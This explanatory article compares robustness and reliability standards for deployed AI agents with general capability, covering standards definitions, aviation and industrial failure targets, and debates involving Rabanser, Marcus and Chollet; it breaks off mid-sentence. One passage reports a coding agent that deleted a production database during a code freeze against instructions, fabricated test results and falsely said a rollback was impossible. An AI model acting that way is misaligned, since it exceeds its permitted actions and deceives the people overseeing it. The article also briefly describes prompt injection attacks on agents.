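# Robustness and reliability standards for AI: deployed products compared with general capability

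## What robustness, reliability and capability mean

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how dependably it does what it is able to do. Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns whether the system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from the ones its makers tested. Capability is what a system can do at all, and developers usually report it as an average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. A pocket calculator has very little capability but excellent reliability. AI models can have the opposite profile. A model may solve a problem that most specialists cannot solve and then get a simple refund wrong, or get the refund right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

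How much a mistake matters depends on how the output is used. In supervised use, a person reviews the output or can step in before it takes effect, so a mistake may only take time to find and fix. In autonomous use, nobody reviews the output, so a mistake such as a wrong refund goes through. This difference matters more with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as searching a database or making a payment.

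### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a company tests two systems for processing invoices, and each gets 90 out of 100 right. System A fails on every handwritten invoice, which make up a tenth of the total, and never fails on anything else. System B has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any invoice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

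In the company's office, the two systems require different amounts of checking. A clerk can process the handwritten invoices and leave the rest to System A. With System B, the clerk can't tell in advance which invoices to set aside, so catching the ten bad ones means checking all hundred.

Suppose each system processes every invoice five times. System A gets 90 per cent of the invoices right all five times and 10 per cent wrong all five times. System B has a 90 per cent chance of getting any given invoice right on each run, so its chance of getting that invoice right all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and its chance of getting it right at least once is 99.999 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of difference with a score they call outcome consistency. For each task they take *p*, the share of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over the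 tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With enough runs, System A would score 1 and System B about 0.64.

Random failure has some advantages. System B can process every kind of invoice, while System A can't read handwriting, so System B is more capable in the sense of what it can do at all. The company could also run System B three times on each invoice and take the majority answer. If errors in different runs were independent, this would cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to at most 2.8 per cent. That is a big assumption, since a model that gets an invoice wrong once may well get it wrong again. Running System A repeatedly would gain nothing. Voting also triples the cost, and it has to happen before the agent acts, because it can't reverse a payment that has already been made.

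The shared score of 90 also leaves out how bad the failures are. Ten misspelt supplier names count the same as ten payments to the wrong account.

### How standards bodies define robustness

An older definition comes from software engineering, in a vocabulary that IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published in 2010 with two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", as reproduced in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering. For example, a robust program might return an error message instead of crashing when it receives a letter where it needs a number.

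For AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) has a different formula, the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) traces this wording to the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the two organisations' general vocabulary for AI. ("Performance" is a trap for readers who come from software. As arc42, a website on software quality, explains, software engineers typically use the word for speed and efficiency, and AI researchers for how well a system does its task.)

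The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a milder definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST took this wording from another ISO/IEC document, so ISO and IEC have published both the "any" and the "a variety of" definitions.

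The definitions differ in two ways, the first of which is the level of performance a system must maintain. The software definition requires correct functioning, whereas the AI definitions require only that the system maintain its own usual level, so a mediocre system can be perfectly robust. This is also true of the measure used by Rabanser and colleagues, who divide accuracy under disturbance by accuracy without it and cap the result at 1. A system that drops from 60 per cent to 57 scores 0.95, while one that drops from 95 to 76 scores 0.80, though it is still far more accurate. A robustness score is therefore easy to misread unless the capability score is shown with it.

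The other difference is the range of circumstances. If "*any* circumstances" is taken literally, no machine meets the definition, and no finite set of tests could show that one did. "A variety" is achievable, but it doesn't specify which circumstances count. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of robustness in EU law, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that abstract definitions always have this problem. Someone has to decide which disturbances count, which aspect of performance must hold steady and how steady it must be, and those decisions make the definition fit one application and not others. They split the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". On the first question, a filter that selects safe videos for children may wrongly exclude some harmless ones, so what must hold steady is its ability to block harmful ones. On the second, a self-driving car needs protection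 against deliberate attack, while a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus may not.

This seems right, and it means that calling a system "robust" without saying more is incomplete, much as calling a place "far" is incomplete without a starting point.

Unlike the software definition, NIST's definition also treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as the same thing, and includes uses that nobody anticipated when building the system. Robustness in this sense starts to look more like intelligence than sturdiness, and the AI researcher François Chollet treats it as one level on a scale of generalisation.

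NIST adopts the engineers' definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Under this definition, reliability concerns the conditions in the specification, and robustness concerns departures from them. By contrast, the quality model for AI systems in ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, as ISO/IEC (2023) notes in the second part of the series on neural networks. Rabanser and colleagues also treat robustness as part of reliability, as one of four dimensions alongside consistency, predictability and safety. This broader definition of reliability is more convenient, because a customer whose agent has failed rarely cares whether the specification covered the conditions.

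### Kinds of disturbance

"Robustness to what" has at least five common answers, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

The mildest source of variation is chance between runs of the same task. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned that randomness off wherever they could, ran each task five times, and still got varying outcomes. They cite causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can differ with how busy the server is. Because the input stays the same, this is strictly a test of consistency, not robustness.

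An agent also needs to handle harmless rewording. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and an agent that handles only one of these is not much use with real customers. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction.

Faulty tools are a particular problem for agents, which work through other software. A database may time out, or a service may return garbled data. A robust agent retries or finds another route, while a fragile one abandons the task or, worse, carries on as if the step had worked. Rabanser and colleagues injected such faults with a probability of 20 per cent. In a separate test, they changed the environment without breaking anything, by reformatting dates or reordering the fields of a record.

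Distribution shift is a broader kind of change, in which the data a system receives in use differ from the data developers trained or tested it on. Tamponi and colleagues describe how, in medicine, the shift can come from a different model of scanner, a different radiation dose, or patients of a different size. It is harder to test for than rewording, because a tester who paraphrases an instruction knows that the right answer is unchanged, whereas new patients can have conditions for which nobody has yet established the right answer. Shift can also happen gradually as the world changes, so a system can pass its tests at launch and perform worse later, even though the system itself has not changed.

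The last kind is deliberate attack, and resistance to it is called adversarial robustness. Tamponi and colleagues separate attacks from naturally occurring changes to the input because an attacker searches for the change, often a tiny one, that is most likely to produce a wrong answer. In an image, the attacker might alter a few pixels. Attacks on agents often use prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will follow it as an instruction. ISO/IEC cautioned in 2021 that the known defences for image recognition worked only "to a certain degree". Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, so a good reliability score on their scale is not evidence that an agent can withstand one.

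### Average case, worst case and nines

Attacks need separate treatment because they change the relevant measure from average-case to worst-case performance. Average-case performance is the success rate over inputs as they normally arrive, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. Worst-case performance is the result on the most damaging input in a stated set.

An input that makes a system fail disastrously might turn up once in a million uses. At 1,000 uses a day, it would appear by chance about once every three years, too rarely to have a measurable effect on the system's average performance. But an attacker who discovers the input can send it a thousand times in a single day.

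Average and worst-case performance require different evidence. Statistical testing on a sample of inputs estimates the average with some level of confidence. To establish a worst case, as ISO/IEC explain, engineers can use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined domain. For a text classifier, the proof might establish how far someone can go in substituting words before the classification could change. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, and for a system that accepts any text, it is hard to define a domain small enough for a proof and large enough to be useful.

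An average can mislead even when nobody is attacking the system. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still score well on average.

For the average case, engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two, 99.9 per cent is three, and each further nine cuts the failures tenfold. For a product with 1,000 uses a day:

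| Success rate | Nines | Failures per day | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 100 | 36,500 |
| 99% | two | 10 | 3,650 |
| 99.9% | three | 1 | 365 |
| 99.99% | four | one every ten days | about 37 |

An increase from 99 to 99.9 per cent is barely visible on a chart of benchmark scores, but it can cut the complaints that staff handle from ten a day to one.

A count of nines means little without its unit. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration targets one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That is nine nines, but it is measured per hour and covers only catastrophes, so it can't be compared directly with a chatbot's success rate per conversation. The count also doesn't show how failures are distributed among users. One failure a day could affect a different customer each time, or the same customer every day because the system can't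 process their surname.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. ISO/IEC (2022) set a low bar in the published version of their AI vocabulary by defining it as a system that handles "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". They contrast this with narrow AI, which addresses one specific problem, and add that many people use AGI to mean systems that can perform every task a human can.

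Both senses cover breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) and level (how well it can do them), but not how dependably it does them. A system that could do every job at an expert's level but failed one time in ten without warning might therefore count as AGI under a definition based on breadth and level. Stricter definitions also require dependable performance, on the grounds that this is part of what people mean when they call a human competent. For example, few people would call an accountant competent if they invented a figure every tenth day. The word "satisfactory" in the ISO/IEC definition could be read as including dependability or leaving it out.

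This raises two questions, and people often use evidence on one as if it settled the other. The first is how reliable a product has to be. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, so the answer must depend at least on who checks the work. It also depends on whether anyone can check and correct it. In a reference entry on robustness, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a space mission, where it is very hard for a person to step in and repair an error. The second question is whether robustness is evidence of general progress. If it is, a system that breaks under small changes is less intelligent than its scores suggest. The alternative is that a system can become broadly and deeply capable first and dependable later.

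## The view that deployed products need reliability as a separate goal

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that developers should treat reliability as a separate goal rather than expect it to improve along with capability. With three co-authors, they tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Most of their argument, though, predates AI agents and comes from engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars, and who learned decades ago that a machine can perform well on average and still be unfit for use.

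Rabanser and colleagues cite a study of more than 80,000 users by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Consistency means behaving the same way each time under the same conditions. When conditions in a nuclear reactor call for a shutdown, the protection system has to respond identically every time, within tight time limits. A system that usually reacted in one second but occasionally took ten might have an excellent average, but engineers couldn't design a reactor around it. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request on only three attempts out of five. One customer would get the money while another with an identical case wouldn't, and the airline may have a legal problem.

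In engineering, robustness means that performance declines gradually instead of collapsing when conditions get worse. The automotive standard ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. For example, a working camera might fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. This concept of a hazard fits AI well, since a language model that misinterprets a rephrased request hasn't malfunctioned either.

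(The paper's main table has a worse car example. It credits a NASA investigation of software-related acceleration in Toyota cars with leading to a recall. In fact NASA's engineers found no electronic cause, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), in a repost of its 2011 announcement. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for sticking pedals and for pedals that floor mats could trap, and those recalls began before the NASA study did.)

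Predictability means that people know in advance how a system is likely to fail, and ideally that the system can detect when it is near its limits. Nuclear risk analysts model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. Many safety systems also have a "safe mode" with fewer functions for when uncertainty gets too high.

An agent's nearest equivalent is a statement of confidence, which has to have both good calibration and good discrimination. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that reviews code might report 70 per cent confidence in every bug it flags and be right 70 per cent of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a programmer decide which reports to check.

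Bounded severity, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, means that failures do limited damage. Aviation is the clearest example because its regulators assign a number to each degree of damage.

### How rare engineers require failures to be

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance for makers of large aircraft that sorts failures by their consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits, all of them orders of magnitude:

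| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity requires the probability of failure to be 100 times lower. The last figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though people often misread it as a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

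Nobody could verify such a number through test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. So in addition to a calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts evidence of how carefully the maker specified, built and checked them, and it requires more care when a failure could do more damage.

Factories and chemical plants use a different scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades protective functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. A protective function might close a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Where such a function acts only occasionally, its level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a group of organisations that apply the standard,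 gives the bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Rabanser and colleagues write that level 4 requires a failure probability of less than 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That figure is the lower end of the level's range, and the standard only requires a probability below the upper end, 10⁻⁴, so theirs is ten times too strict. (For functions that work continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, but the paper gives no unit to suggest that scale.) Neither this slip nor the one about Toyota undermines the four dimensions, but both matter a little because so much of the argument's authority comes from engineering practice.

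Running an AI model several times adds less reliability if the runs tend to fail together. The Association's worked example shows this effect in a pressure-protection system with two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. By the standard's formulas, one valve alone would fail about 1 time in 105, and two fully independent valves would both fail about 1 time in 8,200. But the example assumes that 10 per cent of valve failures have a cause that disables both, and this alone raises the chance of both failing to about 1 in 950. Rabanser and colleagues note that AI agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways.

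These targets may not fully carry over to AI. Classical reliability engineering needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system, and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents currently have none of the three. For example, an agent can reach the right result by a prohibited method, and its users can ask it for almost anything. They therefore offer their dimensions as a working measure of agents' reliability until the formal theory is developed.

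### Why a high success rate isn't enough

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish the two goals in *New Paper*, an essay about the research. Accuracy concerns how often failures happen, while reliability concerns what they are like. In the invoice example, a misspelt supplier name and a payment to the wrong account counted equally against accuracy.

The contrast is slightly too neat, because the FAA's limits are also rates. But the FAA sets a separate rate for each degree of damage, which suggests a more exact version of the argument. The rate of catastrophes is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are catastrophic. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day at 99 per cent accuracy, and one failure in a hundred is catastrophic. It will cause a catastrophe about every ten days. Its developer can make catastrophes ten times rarer by raising accuracy to 99.9 per cent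 across every kind of task, or by preventing nine in ten of the catastrophic failures alone. The second option may not require a better model, which is probably the best reason to treat reliability as a separate goal.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building software with an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when all changes are meant to stop, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) adds that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, and that he then recovered the data manually.

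An agent that can build software and its database can also leave them alone when told to. This one didn't, and its false report about the rollback made the deletion look permanent. In the Princeton terms, the deletion was a failure of bounded severity, and the false report was a failure of predictability, because a user in trouble most needs to know what the system can't do.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. None of these changes makes the model more accurate. With separate databases, the same bad command would destroy test data and customers would notice nothing, which is close in spirit to the FAA's rule about single failures. One incident can't show how common such failures are. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked", which made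 the headline of SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), isn't evidence of what went wrong inside it, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to the cause.

### Autonomy and the three-to-five-nines threshold

Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI systems need to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. They call supervised use augmentation and autonomous use automation. Augmentation tools can be less reliable, which Rabanser and colleagues think explains why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their mistakes. This lower requirement depends on reviewers catching errors. For some tools, high consistency would even be a fault, as with a brainstorming assistant that gave the same ideas every time.

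Reliability matters more when an AI system works without human review. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. He bought a full-fare ticket because of this answer, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages. No employee checked the answer before he relied on it, and it included no warning that it might be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum reliability scores for agents to reach before they move from trials to unsupervised work, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service.

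Some arrangements fall between full human review and none. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described one for call centres in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI systems would take 80 per cent of calls and pass the other 20 per cent to people, each of whom might supervise five systems. This depends heavily on the systems identifying which calls they are likely to get wrong. Otherwise they will pass on calls they could have handled and keep ones they mishandle.

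For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold at three to five nines, or 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy. They state this as their view and don't derive it. The range happens to match levels 3 and 4 of IEC 61508, which is some evidence that it is reasonable. But the match is loose, because the safety levels measure how often a backup fails when it is needed, while the figure for agents measures errors in the main work.

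The right threshold also depends on volume. At five nines, a bank that makes a million payments a day would still get ten wrong every day. An agent that drafts 50 contracts a year at 99 per cent would make one mistake every two years, which a company might well accept if the mistake were cheap to fix. "Three to five nines" is therefore best read as a rough indication of how far 90 per cent falls short, not as a pass-or-fail standard for products.

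### Whether enough accuracy would make the rest irrelevant

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they could be wrong, one of which is that their choice of dimensions and metrics is partly subjective. They say they took the dimensions from established fields and fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that suited their conclusion. That is a good safeguard against bias, though another team could still reasonably choose differently. The older engineering concept of dependability includes availability and ease of maintenance, which Rabanser and colleagues leave out because these depend on the servers and not on the agent's behaviour. That distinction may not matter to a customer whose agent is offline.

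A more serious objection is that accuracy might get so high that nothing else matters. If an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, perhaps people can tolerate the other 1 per cent, even when it is completely unpredictable. The paper rejects this for high-stakes autonomous work, but accepts that reliability would "become a non-issue" at three to five nines of accuracy (99.9 to 99.999 per cent). Its case rests on a forecast that agents based on language models are not on track to reach that level.

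In the paper's Appendix B, Rabanser and colleagues address a stronger form of the objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable. They agree that a model with 100 per cent accuracy is trivially consistent, because it always succeeds, and trivially well calibrated, because it can always express certainty. But they call the point "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future, since researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

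The reply's argument about benchmarks is weak. Harder benchmarks keep the best models from getting perfect scores, but a product with a fixed job, such as explaining an airline's refund policy, could get close to perfect accuracy even while the model behind it does poorly on new benchmarks. The reply works better for products whose makers keep giving them harder jobs.

The paper's own formula for outcome consistency shows how much of the objection is right. If average accuracy over a set of tasks is *a*, and *a* is at least one half, the lowest possible consistency score is (2*a* − 1)², which occurs when every task has the same chance of success. At 60 per cent accuracy this minimum is 0.04, so two agents with that accuracy can differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90 per cent, 0.96 at 99 per cent and 0.996 at 99.9 per cent. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency,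 and from 99 per cent upwards a separate consistency score adds little information.

A score of 99 per cent on a benchmark doesn't limit how far an agent's accuracy can fall when users phrase their requests differently. If the 99 per cent comes from real use, it already includes the odd phrasings and broken tools that users met, which strengthens the objection that reliability needn't be a separate goal. Even then, accuracy doesn't measure how severe the failures are.

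### Whether every nine is equally hard

The authors' remaining doubt is about speed, since reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. They calculate that agents would reach 100 per cent reliability in about three years if the linear trend in their data continued. They reject this projection because they expect going from 90 to 99 per cent to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9, and so on.

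Karpathy made the same claim in his interview with Patel, calling it the "march of nines". He argued that a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. Around 2014 he had a nearly perfect ride in an early Waymo self-driving car and thought the technology was close, but a decade later it was still unfinished.

Both versions of the claim are closer to an assumption than an argument. Rabanser and colleagues say they "expect" it and give no data or mechanism. Karpathy is generalising from one project and is vague about its numbers. He says his five years at Tesla brought "maybe three nines or two nines. I don't know what it is". His nines refer to how often a system works, whereas those of Rabanser and colleagues refer to a composite score that averages consistency, predictability and robustness. A score of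 99 per cent on that composite doesn't mean one failure in a hundred tasks.

The claim that each additional nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of work *w* is also less pessimistic than it sounds. It implies that the failure rate falls exponentially, to 10^(−*W*/*w*) after total work *W*, and many things improve more slowly than that. For example, if developers could fix a fault only after seeing it happen, each nine would need about ten times as much testing as the one before, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks takes about ten times as many tasks to show up as one that occurs once in 1,000.

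Patel objected that much of the decade of work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Putting a model to work in a new field might then be more like moving a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability models already have, and said that language models still have many gaps. He also thought software might be harder than driving in some ways, because it covers many more kinds of task and a single mistake can expose millions of people's data.

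If Karpathy's recollection is right, each nine took Tesla 20 to 30 months. An agent that is 90 per cent reliable needs two to four more nines to reach the Princeton threshold, which would take roughly three to ten years at Tesla's pace. The low end is about the same as the straight-line projection that the Princeton researchers reject.

Reliability might not need its own programme of work, even if each additional nine did take the same amount of effort. The nines could come from general improvements in models, made by developers who were only trying to raise capability. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning or giving models more computation when they answer, will make agents better in all respects, or whether each dimension of reliability will need "painstaking work".

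## The view that robustness is part of general intelligence

Some researchers see brittleness as a sign of limited intelligence as well as an engineering problem. If a system answers a question correctly and then fails on a slightly altered version, they argue, it never understood the question, and its scores overstate its intelligence. On this view, improving reliability as a separate goal would address the failures but not the lack of understanding that causes them.

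Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the best-known defender of this view. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he defines robust AI as intelligence that people can count on to apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems and transfer what it learns between contexts, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. He calls this a more modest goal than AGI and a vital step towards it.

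Marcus contrasts robust AI with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases and fails in others that look much the same. One vision system generally recognised school buses, but not one tipped on its side on a snowy road. A reading system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in one Super Bowl. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, it answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

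### Shortcut learning

A system can pass a test without learning what the test was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

They demonstrated this by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of appearance. It could not have worked out from the training pictures which rule its makers wanted, since both rules fit. Counting white pixels would also have worked,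 because the moons were smaller.

Developers usually test a system on data from the same source as its training data, so any shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the system learned the intended rule. To find out, a tester has to use examples where the shortcut fails. If a system might be recognizing cows by the grass around them, for example, the tester can use photographs of cows on a beach. More data from the same source may not help, because most of the cows in it will also be standing on grass.

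Shortcuts can be hard to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about pneumonia itself. It identified the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could make a fair guess from how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers never credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results just as well.

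Shortcut learning is the strongest part of the case that brittleness reveals a lack of understanding, because it explains why high scores and strange failures so often occur together. But it supports a narrower conclusion than Marcus's. Geirhos and colleagues point out that animals and people take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour turned out to be smelling the paint. A student who memorises a chapter may outscore a classmate who understands it. In each case the shortcut shows that the rat or student lacks the specific ability the test was supposed to measure, but nobody would conclude that the student lacks general intelligence. Geirhos and colleagues also say that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

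Shortcuts also explain consistent failures better than inconsistent ones. A shortcut would explain why System A from the invoice example always fails on handwriting, where its rule doesn't work. It explains System B less well, because System B gets the same invoice right on one run and wrong on the next, although no cue has changed. This inconsistency is a serious problem for a product, but it is weaker evidence that the system lacks understanding.

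### Marcus's diagnosis

Marcus thinks the underlying problem is that neural networks don't learn abstract rules or keep track of what is happening in the world. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he says that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He illustrates this with a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but when the input is 1111 it typically outputs 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy every digit.

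The training examples fit both rules, "copy everything" and "copy three digits and write 0". People prefer the first because they expect every digit to work the same way. Marcus claims that AI needs an equivalent of this expectation, such as the ability to operate on variables, as in algebra.

Marcus's main example in 2020 of a failure to keep track of the world was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. He gave it a story in which someone drops off clothes at the dry cleaners and hasn't yet collected them. When he asked where the clothes were, it answered "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it put the total at seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but they were wrong. Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no "cognitive model", an internal record of particular things and how they change. His children, aged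 five and seven, could form one immediately. When he asked them whether an elephant would fit on the mat in a sentence they had just read, the older one said it depended on the size of the mat.

Marcus's remedy was a hybrid system combining learning from data with the explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning of older AI. He considered this necessary for robust intelligence but not sufficient. Older systems were not robust either. Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, could draw sophisticated conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the story into formal logic. Marcus suspected that Cyc was brittle too.

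Marcus's GPT-2 examples are now out of date, because current language models answer both questions easily. In 2020 he compared waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever more training text to "waiting for a miracle", and predicted that systems without structured internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". Either training has since produced such models inside the networks, or this much progress was possible without them, or developers supplied the missing part in some other way.

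Marcus favours the last explanation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, he concedes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is "a real advance". But he thinks much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, and he calls this a vindication of hybrid AI. That is partly fair, since these tools manipulate symbols and catch errors. But his 2020 proposal was much more specific. He called for rich models of the world and large stores of abstract knowledge, and a code interpreter provides neither. The language model still has to identify the problem before it can write a program to solve it.

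### The argument in 2026

As AI has improved, Marcus has pointed less to its simple mistakes and more to what AGI means. In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that success on benchmarks isn't enough to show such competence.

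Their evidence includes a study that compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the human evaluators. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models remained confident. This is a better example than the frogs because comparing only the final answers would hide the difference. This kind of failure also matters most when nobody checks the output.

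Their appeal to history is less convincing. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and say that robustness is at its core. The definition does require breadth, but Legg and Hutter's formal version is a weighted average of performance over environments, so occasional failures lower a system's score without disqualifying it. Such an average can hide those failures, as can the benchmark averages that Marcus criticises.

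The hardest case for his view came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for it, and few other fields have comparable tools.

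Marcus compared the proof to the victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also powers the coding agent Marcus had praised in May. His point about Lean is stronger. When a checker rejects every faulty step, a model can fail many times and still produce a correct proof, so the proof reveals very little about how often the model is right. Marcus had made a similar complaint in October about a large release of mathematical results, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He objected that OpenAI hadn't published the failure rate, and said the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all.

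Critics of AI sceptics often accuse them of moving the goalposts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes people who respond to each new achievement by insisting that nobody ever doubted it, then naming something else that would change their minds. He doesn't mention Marcus by name, and the criticism only partly fits Marcus, who set his standard, the dependability of an ordinary adult, in 2020 and still applies something close to it. But Marcus has never quantified that standard, so it is hard to tell how far current systems fall short or what result would satisfy him.

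### Chollet's levels of generalisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives a more principled reason not to be impressed by any single achievement. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a program might play well only because its developers built in the knowledge or supplied huge amounts of training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it copes better with situations that neither it nor its developers have met before.

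He sorts systems into four levels by how unfamiliar those situations are:

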